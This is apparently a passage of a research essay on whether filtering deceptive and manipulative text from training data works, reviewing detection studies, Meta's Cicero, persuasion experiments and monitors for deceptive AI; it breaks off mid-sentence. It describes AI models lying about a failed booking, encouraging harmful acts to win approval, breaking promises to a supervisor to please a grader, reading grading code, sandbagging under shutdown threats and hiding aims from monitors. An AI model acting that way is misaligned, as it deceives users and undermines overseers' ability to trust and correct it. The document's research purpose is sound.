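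The Friday email is deceptive because its writer knows that the supplier's threat is false and wants the clerk to believe it. Neither the knowledge nor the intention is stated in the email. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines a text as deceptive if its author argues for something the author doesn't believe. Under that definition, someone who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat is wrong but honest. Someone who doubts that the Earth goes round the Sun, but writes that it does to seem well informed, is deceiving people with a true statement. Checking the facts therefore can't settle whether a text is deceptive.

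Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-independent deception*, try to avoid the problem of reading minds. They ask whether the target would still comply after learning the truth. An action A deceives a target T if:

P(C | K(A, T)) < P(C | A)

Here C is the target's compliance, and K(A, T) is the same action plus a full, truthful account of what the sender privately knows. Suppose 30 clerks in 100 pay when they receive the Friday email, but only 1 in 100 pays when they also learn who sent it. The drop of 29 percentage points measures how deceptive the email is.

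Their example is a lawsuit over microwave pasta labeled "ready in 3½ minutes". A researcher could show the product to two groups of shoppers and tell only the second group that the time leaves out adding the water. If significantly fewer people in the second group buy it, the label is deceptive. This would work for one label, but nobody can run an experiment on every document in a training set. The formula is also very broad. It would cover a shop assistant who doesn't mention their commission, if customers who knew about it would buy less.

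Definitions of manipulation also depend on facts outside the text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, counts any deliberate attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as manipulation, and as harmful even when it fails. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Anyone labeling text by the Act's standard therefore has to estimate its effect on readers.

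| Element of a definition | What a labeller has to know | Does it appear in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The facts | Sometimes, if the labeller can check them |
| Writer's disbelief | What the writer privately thought | Almost never, unless the writer confesses |
| Intent to mislead | Why the writer wrote it | Rarely |
| Hidden aim | What the writer left out | No |
| Exploited weakness | What the reader fears or wants | Often, as a deadline, flattery or guilt |
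| Bypassed reasoning | How the reader decided | No, though a reply may give a hint |
| Harm | What happened next | Only in a later account |

A filter has the best chance of catching text that exploits people's weaknesses, but obvious pressure may not be the most effective form of manipulation. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of Gemini 3 Pro's manipulative cues didn't consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. A filter that looks for such cues could therefore miss successful manipulation while catching clumsy attempts.

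The other elements mostly become visible when somebody explains them afterwards, as Ellen does in her account of the romance scam. A careful labeller could therefore be more confident in labelling her account than Mark's messages, even though her account is the one a developer would rather keep.

### Advertisements, novels and white lies

Some common kinds of writing would be hard to label even for someone who knew everything about the text. The table sorts them by the usual definitions of deception and manipulation.

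| Text | Deceptive? | Manipulative? | What could mislead a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement: "Only three left at this price" | Only if the shop has more | Arguably, even if true, because it hurries the buyer | Honest and dishonest shops use the same words |
| Negotiator: "I can't go above $9,000" | Yes, if the real limit is $11,000 | Doubtful, because both sides expect bluffing | The real limit isn't in the text |
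| Novel about a swindler | The characters deceive each other, but the novelist deceives nobody | Only within the story | The dialogue looks like a real fraud |
| Satirical news story | No, if readers are supposed to get the joke | No | Its claims are false |
| Therapy manual | No | No, if the patient knows and shares the aim | It explains how to change beliefs and feelings |
| Scam warning | No | No | It quotes the scam |
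| White lie: "I love the scarf" | Yes, if the speaker hates it | Rarely | It looks like sincere thanks |

A developer would probably want to keep most of these. A model trained without any examples of bluffing might advise a user to accept the first offer in a negotiation, and one trained without white lies would misunderstand much polite conversation.

A definition of deception that required harm would exclude satire and other harmless cases, but somebody would have to decide what counts as harm. Verma and colleagues leave harm out because a computer would need either a definition of it or a complete list of harms. Their taxonomy therefore includes satire and parody as deception with harmless goals, so a filter built on it would need a second label to separate them from fraud.

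*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly sets out a taxonomy that separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. People can agree that a text is manipulative and still disagree about whether the manipulation is wrong, as an example from *IMPACTeen*, a collection of Polish texts about teenagers, illustrates. Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the texts, had people edit them for realism, and then collected labels from teenagers, parents, teachers, psychologists and communication experts.

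In one text, a mother tells her son Kuba that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans, and compares him with a smartly dressed classmate. A teenager and a communication expert both found the influence clearly visible. The teenager thought it could significantly harm Kuba by lowering his self-esteem. The expert rated the consequences as moderate, and pointed out that Kuba also used a persuasion technique when he said everyone wears such jeans. A company filtering such conversations would have to choose whose judgement to follow.

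### Do lies leave a trace in the writing?

A filter could identify lies without knowing what the writer believes if liars wrote differently from honest people. Psychologists have proposed many such differences. Lying takes effort, so liars may write shorter, simpler texts with less detail. They may also avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, or use more negative words because they feel guilty. Several computer programs have used clues like these to detect lies with apparent success.

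Velutharambath and colleagues suspected that the programs had learned quirks of how researchers collected the examples. To build some collections of hotel reviews, for example, researchers took the honest reviews from websites and commissioned the fake ones. A program could score well on these collections by telling the two groups of writers apart, without learning anything about lying.

To avoid this, the researchers built three collections, called DeFaBel, in which they knew what each writer believed. For the first, German-speaking participants argued for an assigned statement and then reported whether they believed it. But arguing for something can change a person's mind, so for the other two, one German and one English, the researchers asked about beliefs first. Each participant saw ten statements in five contradictory pairs, such as "camels store fat in their humps" and "camels store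 water in their humps". Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear on a public forum.

| Collection | Honest texts | Deceptive texts |
|---|---|---|
| German, belief reported afterwards | 388 | 643 |
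| German, belief reported first | 484 | 484 |
| English, belief reported first | 402 | 402 |

None of the supposed clues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) had earlier tested 128 clues on the first collection and also found no significant correlations after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, 13 clues passed the usual threshold, when about 6 would be expected to pass by chance. Those 13 correlations were tiny, between −0.095 and 0.068 on a scale from −1 to 1.

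The researchers also ran the analysis on four older English collections. Some clues reached statistical significance there, but they were weak and inconsistent. For example, a standard measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was associated with honesty when people gave opinions, but with deception when they described their plans for the week.

Classifiers followed the same pattern. On one older collection, in which people argued for and against their own views on subjects such as abortion, a small language model trained on the examples reached an F1 score of nearly 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and random guessing would score about 0.5. On all three DeFaBel collections, classifiers scored close to random guessing. Chatbots did no better, and using larger ones such as GPT-4o did not improve the results substantially. With a simple prompt, the chatbots labelled most texts honest.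 When the researchers asked smaller models to reason first, the models labelled more texts deceptive but did not become much more accurate.

The chatbots' explanations suggest that they confused honesty with accuracy. One participant believed that camels store water in their humps but wrote, correctly, that the humps hold fat. The open model Mistral called this text honest because the information was accurate. But it also judged a text honest when its author knew that the humps hold fat and wrote that they hold water. These chatbots are now well behind the best ones, but a stronger model wouldn't find the author's belief in the text either.

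This is strong evidence that people can lie without changing how they write. It is weaker evidence that earlier successes came from quirks of data collection, because the researchers inferred this from the pattern of scores and didn't isolate the quirks. They suggest another explanation, that persuasive arguments take a similar form whether or not the writer believes them. Their participants had little to lose, and the researchers caution that lies with serious consequences might leave clearer traces.

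DeFaBel also makes filtering harder than it often is in practice. Different writers believed opposite things about the same subjects, so a text's content revealed little about whether its author was honest. A fraudster, by contrast, eventually has to ask for money, and a filter can look for that request.

The result also weakens the case for keeping deceptive text. If a classifier trained on labelled lies can't tell them from honest arguments, a language model reading the same lies without labels has little chance of learning to detect them. No filter could reliably remove such texts, but keeping them in the training data would do little for detection.

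### Clues shared by phishing, fake reviews and fake news

Verma and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from real examples of deception. They collected phishing emails, fraudulent job advertisements, fake product reviews, fake news and false political statements, along with genuine counterparts for each. They removed material that might reveal which texts were deceptive, such as the name of a news source, then looked for features of the writing that helped identify deception.

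Seventeen features helped detect deception in all five collections. They were six words ("and", "in", "is", "of", "on" and "the"), ten grammatical categories and a measure of capital letters. The researchers take this as evidence that very different kinds of deception share common clues. But their selection procedure ranked features by how much they helped, so "the" could rank highly in every collection even if deceivers used it more in some and less in others.

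They then trained detectors on one kind of deception and tested them on the others. The detectors beat a coin flip on F1 in 10 of the 20 combinations and clearly did worse in 8. A coin flip is a low baseline here, because a detector that flags every text always scores higher. If q is the share of deceptive texts, the coin flip scores q/(0.5 + q) and flagging everything scores 2q/(1 + q). For the phishing collection, where q is 0.4, these scores are 0.44 and 0.57.

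Some of the detectors seem to have flagged nearly everything as deceptive. In a separate test, one trained on fake news had an F1 of 0.575 on the phishing collection but classified only 41% of the emails correctly. Flagging every email would have given an F1 of 0.571 and classified 40% correctly. The researchers also report that the fake-news detector transferred well to job advertisements, where it classified 92.6% correctly. But 95.8% of the advertisements were genuine, so approving them all would have been more accurate.

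Their results for training and testing on the same kind of deception are more useful to a developer. A small language model classified 98.8% of phishing emails and 99.7% of news stories correctly, but only 71% of product reviews and 64% of political statements. Calling every political statement true would have scored 56%. Training one model on all five kinds gave similar results. A filter trained on many phishing emails could therefore probably find phishing, though the highest scores may partly reflect differences between the sources of the genuine and fake examples. A filter for one-sentence political claims would do little better than labeling every claim true.

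The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things. Velutharambath and colleagues tested whether a writer's disbelief in an argument shows in its style, while Verma and colleagues tested whether whole messages from known scams look different from ordinary ones. A filter for training data would mostly be separating deceptive messages from ordinary ones, and would probably do this well only for kinds of deception that someone has already collected.

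### How far people agree about manipulation

A classifier for manipulation learns from human labels, and people often disagree about them. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three students label each of 4,000 conversations from film scripts. All three agreed on 2,915 conversations, or 73%. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce, was 0.596. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used conversations among several people, with five students labelling each, and kappa was lower, at 0.429. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label. They struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence, presumably because a denial is manipulative only if the speaker did what they are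 denying.

Annotators can agree often and still have a low kappa. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators checked an AI scorer's findings about conversations between AI agents. Pairs of annotators agreed 77% of the time on whether the scorer had correctly identified a false claim, but kappa was only 0.01. Chance alone would have produced almost the same agreement, because the annotators accepted most of the findings. On findings of persuasion, they agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. When the annotators labelled whole conversations themselves, their agreement with the scorer was higher, at 0.45.

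More capable models still disagree. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro label the sales techniques in 75 product descriptions. The three models generally agreed with each other less than human labellers did, especially on the more subjective techniques. The researchers therefore kept a label only when all three models agreed. A filter could use the same rule to delete fewer harmless documents, but it would miss more manipulative ones.

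GPT-4 Turbo often flagged film conversations as manipulative when they weren't. The MentalManip researchers checked 1,378 conversations that it had flagged in the scripts and found only 464 to be manipulative. In a later test on 899 conversations that all three students had called harmless, it flagged 312. It tended to mistake swearing and other rudeness for manipulation. On a mix of manipulative and harmless conversations, it was right 66% of the time, less than the score of about 69% it would have got by calling everything manipulative. A few examples in the prompt raised its score to 72%, and an older open model trained on the students' labels reached 77%.

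GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer models would probably do better. But the researchers also trained models on seven existing collections of text about toxicity or mental health, and none notably improved the detection of manipulation. A developer therefore can't just reuse a toxicity filter. The result is also a reason to be cautious about applying the toxicity experiments of Longpre and colleagues or Li and colleagues to manipulation.

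### What a fairly accurate filter would delete

Even with a much better classifier, most of the deleted text could be harmless, because manipulative documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a training set's 100 million documents are manipulative, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would remove 900,000 manipulative documents and 4.95 million harmless ones.

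| | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million manipulative documents | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| 99 million other documents | 4,950,000 | 94,050,000 |

Only 15% of the 5.85 million deleted documents are manipulative. For 90% of deletions to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in a thousand. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of the documents are manipulative, and nobody can measure that share without first choosing a definition. If a broader definition made 10% of the documents manipulative, two-thirds of the deletions would be correct, but only because the developer had counted more text as manipulative.

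The 5% of harmless documents lost to the filter probably wouldn't be a random sample, so losing them might matter more than losing a random 5%. Suppose the collection includes 50,000 fraud warnings, and the filter deletes half of them because they quote scams. This would add 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate of false alarms, so a developer who watched only that rate wouldn't notice. To preserve the model's ability to detect manipulation, the developer would have to measure errors separately on warnings, victims' accounts and court reports.

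The filter reduces the share of manipulative documents from 1% to about 0.1%. The 100,000 manipulative documents that remain would probably be harder to recognise than the ones it caught, and so closer to the subtle manipulation that Skladany fears most. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Whose text the filters remove

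The errors also affect some groups of people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven existing filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. Five of the filters use word lists or classifiers to look for harmful language, and all five removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The word list used to filter C4, for example, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

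This is partly because the list targets sexual words. Pornographic actors were the most frequently removed group of Western women, though they weren't among the five most common occupations before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that a developer may want to remove those passages, but doing so also removes much of the text about a particular group of women.

The filters often flagged different text as harmful. One classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and a second flagged only 36% of those. Of the two word lists, one mostly caught pornography, while the other mostly caught racist and sexist terms, and its five most frequent matches included the harmless phrase "married to". Two quality filters, which compared pages with Wikipedia or with links that Reddit users had recommended, couldn't replace the harm filters. The one based on Reddit links removed 45% of the sentences but kept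 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

Nobody has run the same comparison on filters for manipulation, but research on lying suggests which groups' writing they might misjudge. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that people writing in a second language give simpler, less detailed accounts, which resemble the supposed style of a liar even when they are true. They also cite studies in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less, while liars from collectivistic cultures used it more. A filter that treated simple writing and infrequent use of "I" as signs of lying could delete honest text by immigrants writing in a second language and miss lies by people from collectivistic cultures.

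A developer could avoid some of these mistakes by sorting documents by source. Stranisci and Hardmeier list one model, Falcon, whose makers blocked whole websites. For manipulation, a developer could start by deleting or labeling archives of reported phishing emails, which somebody has already established are fraudulent. It could also put police advice pages and victims' forums on a protected list. The Friday email would be easy to find in such an archive, but Mark's messages to Ellen would be much harder to find if they were in an ordinary chat log that nobody had reported.

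## Would the skill return without the text?

Even if a developer removed every scam, sales trick and swindler's confession from the pretraining data, the model might still learn to manipulate during post-training or while talking to people. In that case, the filter would have made the model worse at detecting manipulation, with very little benefit.

A model could infer how manipulation works from everyday text, as Skladany concedes. A customer's complaint about a pushy salesman shows how a deadline pressures people, and a parent's story about a child who sulks to get a later bedtime shows how people use sulking to get their way. Nobody has measured how much a model could learn about manipulation from such material, but a filter could hardly remove it without removing most writing about people.

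Users could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, which largely worked for the filtered biology models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Training could also reward manipulation directly. Developers often reward a model for pleasing users or winning games, and this strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward. This route has the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from models that had already been trained on plenty of manipulative text.

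### Cicero and its honest labels

Meta's Cicero (2022) is the closest real example of an AI trained on text selected for honesty. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes a system in which a planning program chose the moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters turned the plan into messages. The model had learned from 12.9 million messages that people sent during 40,408 online games.

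To make the language model follow a plan, the researchers had to label each of those messages with the moves it implied. They trained another model to infer these moves from the conversation, because the moves a player made didn't always match the message. A player who wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" might have attacked Belgium instead. They trained this second model only on turns that looked truthful. To select them, they scored each turn by how likely it was that somebody would next write something like "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

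Only this labelling model learned from the "truthful" data. The model that wrote Cicero's dialogue was trained on nearly all the messages, including the lies. The false promise about Belgium stayed in the training data, labelled with a plan to give support, so the model learned to write those words when given that plan. During play, it received Cicero's real plan for the current turn. Meta's method was therefore closer to labelling deceptive text than to deleting it.

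Cicero also filtered its own messages before sending them. A set of 16 classifiers checked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter checked for messages that contradicted the plan and caught 65% of them. A third estimated how each message would affect the other players' moves and blocked those that would hurt Cicero's prospects. The researchers added it because, when Cicero wrote honestly about its plans, it sometimes warned the player it was about to attack. Meta lists both maximising value and consistency with Cicero's plans among the purposes of the filtering. The two purposes can conflict, and a message that leaves out the attack can pass both tests and still mislead.

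### Cicero's lies

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know it was an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues called its dialogue "largely honest and helpful", and a Meta researcher said it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally.

Peter Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed. Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". Their 2023 survey, also called *AI Deception*, describes several deceptions that the Meta paper hadn't reported. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England had believed the promise and they could attack. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When a player asked where it had been during a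 ten-minute outage, Cicero claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design explains some of this. It recalculated its plan each time it sent or received a message, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and break it after the plan changed. That might explain the attack on Russia. Park and colleagues point out that replanning can't explain the promise to England, which Cicero made after agreeing on the invasion with Germany. But Cicero planned only the current turn, and for later turns it imitated what human players tend to do. The promise misled England, but it may have been an imitation of a friendly ally and not part of a scheme.

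The labels covered only moves, so they didn't apply to the girlfriend excuse, which the language model had presumably learned from people explaining their own absences. Meta never removed deception from the training text, so Cicero isn't an example of deception returning after removal. It shows that a rule against one kind of lie can miss others, and that choosing messages by how much they help the sender can favour those that leave information out.

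### How well did Cicero deceive and persuade?

Park and colleagues picked out examples but didn't count how often Cicero lied. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people recorded their intended moves before negotiating, and marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected were lies. A program then compared the moves players promised or suggested with the moves they made.

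| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a promise about a move | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

Cicero broke promises and persuaded other players half as often as people did, and it aroused twice as much suspicion. This may be partly because the players knew an AI was in the game. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, mostly through strategy. When copies of Cicero played one another, the best form of communication gained a player only about 0.2 extra supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

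These counts don't refute Park and colleagues. The program detected only promises about particular moves, so it would probably have missed a false offer of friendship, and only about half of the broken promises it flagged were real. Cicero may well have lied less than people do and still told some lies that mattered a lot. Meta's labels may have made Cicero more honest, but nobody trained a second Cicero without them, so their effect is unknown.

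### Rewarding persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making a model more persuasive after pretraining. In this much larger experiment, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

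| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The second and third rows come from two open Llama models. The researchers trained them by imitation on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. For the reward method, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies each time, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A later version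 of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one.

A prompt telling the model to argue from facts was as effective as the reward model. It raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. Any user can write such a prompt, whatever the developer left out of pretraining.

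Examples of successful persuasion added little and selection for success added a lot, but this is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The reward model only picked the best of a dozen replies that the Llama models could already write after training on a large part of the internet. If a filter had left a model unable to write a persuasive reply, the reward model would have had none to pick.

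Most of this persuasion also wasn't manipulation. The models persuaded best when they supplied many factual claims, and raters judged 81% of all claims accurate. But rewarding persuasion lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, while imitation raised it by 4.9. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of trying to say more. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

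### Rewarding approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for pleasing simulated users, and it began to manipulate them. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

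In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but its tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them it had booked the ticket. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody gave the model examples to copy.

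The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and only 2% easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background information in the prompt and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Filtering the new training data helped only in some cases. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. In the booking task this stopped the outright lies, but the model began to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter had trouble detecting this kind of manipulation, for much the same reason that a pretraining filter would have trouble with the director who holds back a real invoice until Friday. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up three-quarters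 of the training data.

The researchers simulated the users in this experiment and deliberately made them reward bad behaviour. The result shows how training can exploit weak feedback, but not how often real users would give it. Llama-3's pretraining data also presumably included text about both lying travel agents and bad therapists, so reward may have brought out behaviour the model had already learned.

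### Honest arguments, dishonest causes

A developer might respond by keeping deceptive examples out of post-training too. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Emergent Persuasion*. They took 1,294 arguments on harmless topics, removed the 280 deceptive ones and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the rest. Then they presented the model with simulated users who doubted various claims, and recorded how often it tried to persuade them without being told to.

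| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful act | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial political view | 78% | 77% |

Truthful arguments about harmless subjects made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. It seems to have learned to take any side and argue for it. Pushing the model's activations towards persuasion, or towards traits such as flattery, didn't reliably have the same effect.

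The numbers count attempts regardless of quality, so a clumsy argument for a conspiracy theory counts as much as a clever one. The researchers also reported only one training run. Still, a company that fine-tuned a shopping assistant on honest sales pitches could get a similar unexpected result, and a filter for deceptive text would not have removed any of the pitches.

### Pleasing the grader

Reward can also change whether a model follows its developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 did what their developers wanted or what they thought their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, would reward. The versions came from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

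What the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and the leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the roles reversed. Both copies then got a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

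| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Training made o3 much more responsive to the grader, not simply more dishonest. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. Later versions also matched the grader's preference more often than earlier ones on choices with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code.

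Removing scam emails from pretraining wouldn't obviously affect whether o3 breaks a promise, because doing so takes no special skill and o3's choice depended on what it expected to gain. A developer could instead remove text about how graders work, since the experiment changed the model's behaviour through documents on that subject. But a model also learns about graders by being trained with them, and some versions of o3 searched for the grading program and read it.

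### What a filter might still do

A supporter of filtering can accept all of this and still argue that a filter makes manipulation harder to learn, because training by reward can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose an unfiltered model lies about a failed booking once in 100 replies. In 1,000 replies, it would tell about ten lies that training could reward. If filtering cut the rate to one in 10,000, the chance of even one lie in 1,000 replies would be only about 10%.

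Earlier experiments give this argument some support. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing film reviews in German, but it never started using German unless it had been trained on descriptions of a chatbot that did. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also slow to relearn biology, though they were trained on papers rather than with rewards. But lying about a booking is easier to discover by trial and error than virology or answering an English prompt in German, because it takes only one false sentence, which a model may produce by accident. Filtering might make a model much slower to learn something like Mark's six-week romance scam, but hardly any slower to learn the booking lie.

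Filtering would also remove ready-made scripts. Cicero's girlfriend excuse looks like one. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models on thousands of successful conversations made them barely more persuasive, which suggests that scripts matter little in a nine-minute political argument. They may matter more to a scammer who has to know when to mention money. Nobody has tested this by removing scripts from the training data.

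The most hopeful version of the reply is that a model without a habit of manipulation might have to work out each trick step by step, in writing, where its developer could read it. There is no direct evidence for this, and related results are discouraging. When Williams and colleagues had their trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs of attention to grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the model never mentioned it. These models weren't trained on filtered data, so a model that was might reason more openly at first, though it could then learn from rewards to stop doing so.

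### Relearning to deceive without relearning to detect

Training with rewards might restore a model's ability to manipulate without restoring its ability to detect manipulation. The booking model got better ratings by lying, but nothing in its training rewarded it for noticing other people's lies. It did learn to spot gullible users, which takes some insight into people, but that insight is more useful for choosing whom to deceive than for recognizing a deceptive message.

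Whether detection recovers probably depends on what the developer rewards. Training a model to please users doesn't reward it for doubting them. Training it to win at Diplomacy against players who lie should reward some form of caution, because a player that believes every promise will lose. Cicero had a form of caution that depended little on recognising lies. It predicted what a player would do from both the conversation and that player's interests, and never classified a message as deceptive. People succeeded in only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade it, compared with 21.1% of their attempts to persuade one another. That may be caution or a general resistance to suggestions, because the figure doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones.

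Researchers could test this by pretraining two models, one with manipulative text and one without, and then giving both the same training for user approval. Before and after the approval training, they would measure how often each model manipulates users and how well it tells fraudulent requests from genuine ones. If the filtered model ended up manipulating users as often as the other but remained worse at detecting fraud, filtering would have weakened its ability to protect people without a lasting reduction in manipulation. If it still lagged in both, the developer could try to restore detection alone by rewarding the model for correctly sorting real invoices from fake ones.

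## Could a monitor trained on filtered text catch a deceptive AI?

A *monitor* is a system, often another language model, that checks what an AI writes, or its internal activations, for signs of deception. Its job is much like that of the clerk reading the Friday email, except that the possible deception comes from a machine. Critics of filtering also object that if a company deletes descriptions of AIs misleading their developers, its monitor may not recognize the signs.

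Suppose an AI agent now handles the clerk's invoices. It reports, "I rang the supplier and confirmed the account number," although it rang nobody. A monitor trained on stories of agents claiming work they hadn't done might check the agent's log for the call, while a monitor trained without such stories might accept the report.

Some monitors catch lies by using learned patterns in how liars behave, as the objection assumes, but others examine the activations of the AI they are checking or compare its answers with one another. Filtering the monitored AI's training text could harm the performance of these other monitors more than filtering their own training text. No published experiment appears to have trained a monitor on text without deception and measured how many lies it caught, so any estimate of the damage has to be inferred from monitors trained on ordinary text.

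### Reading what the AI writes

The simplest monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and judges whether the AI lied. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. Some models gave a false account of a product recall to protect an employer. Others played chess badly after the prompt threatened them with shutdown for playing well. When the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, whether it had lied, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. *AUROC* is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. Smaller models did little better than guessing.

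Some of these lies were easy to catch because the transcript contained an instruction to lie. A monitor can detect such an instruction even if it has learned little about how liars behave.

The same is true of the invented phone call, if the monitor can see the agent's log. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) calls this a *contextual falsehood*, because the transcript contains the evidence against it. If someone has trained the agent to favour one supplier and to deny doing so, its denial is an *introspective falsehood*. An ordinary agent could truthfully write the same words, so the transcript alone can't show whether they are false.

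Filtering the monitor's training text probably wouldn't matter much in the phone call case, because the monitor only has to compare the report with the log. It could matter more for the biased agent, because the monitor would have to consider that an AI might have a hidden aim, then look for a pattern across many reasonable-sounding recommendations.

A monitor can sometimes read the AI's private reasoning as well. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained one model to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it knew she was female and should deny it. A monitor needs little exposure to manipulative text to catch that lie. Across several such models, GPT-5.5 Pro, reading the reasoning, had a *balanced accuracy* of 0.82, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.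 But the researchers had kept only lies where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave a monitor that reads reasoning an advantage.

### Probing the AI's activations

A probe takes the monitored model's activations as input and doesn't need to understand the transcript. The best-known deception probes come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues there trained one in 2025 using simple facts. They instructed a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then followed both instructions with the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learned to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers left out the activations from the last few words of each statement, so the probe couldn't rely on whether the finished statement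 was true.

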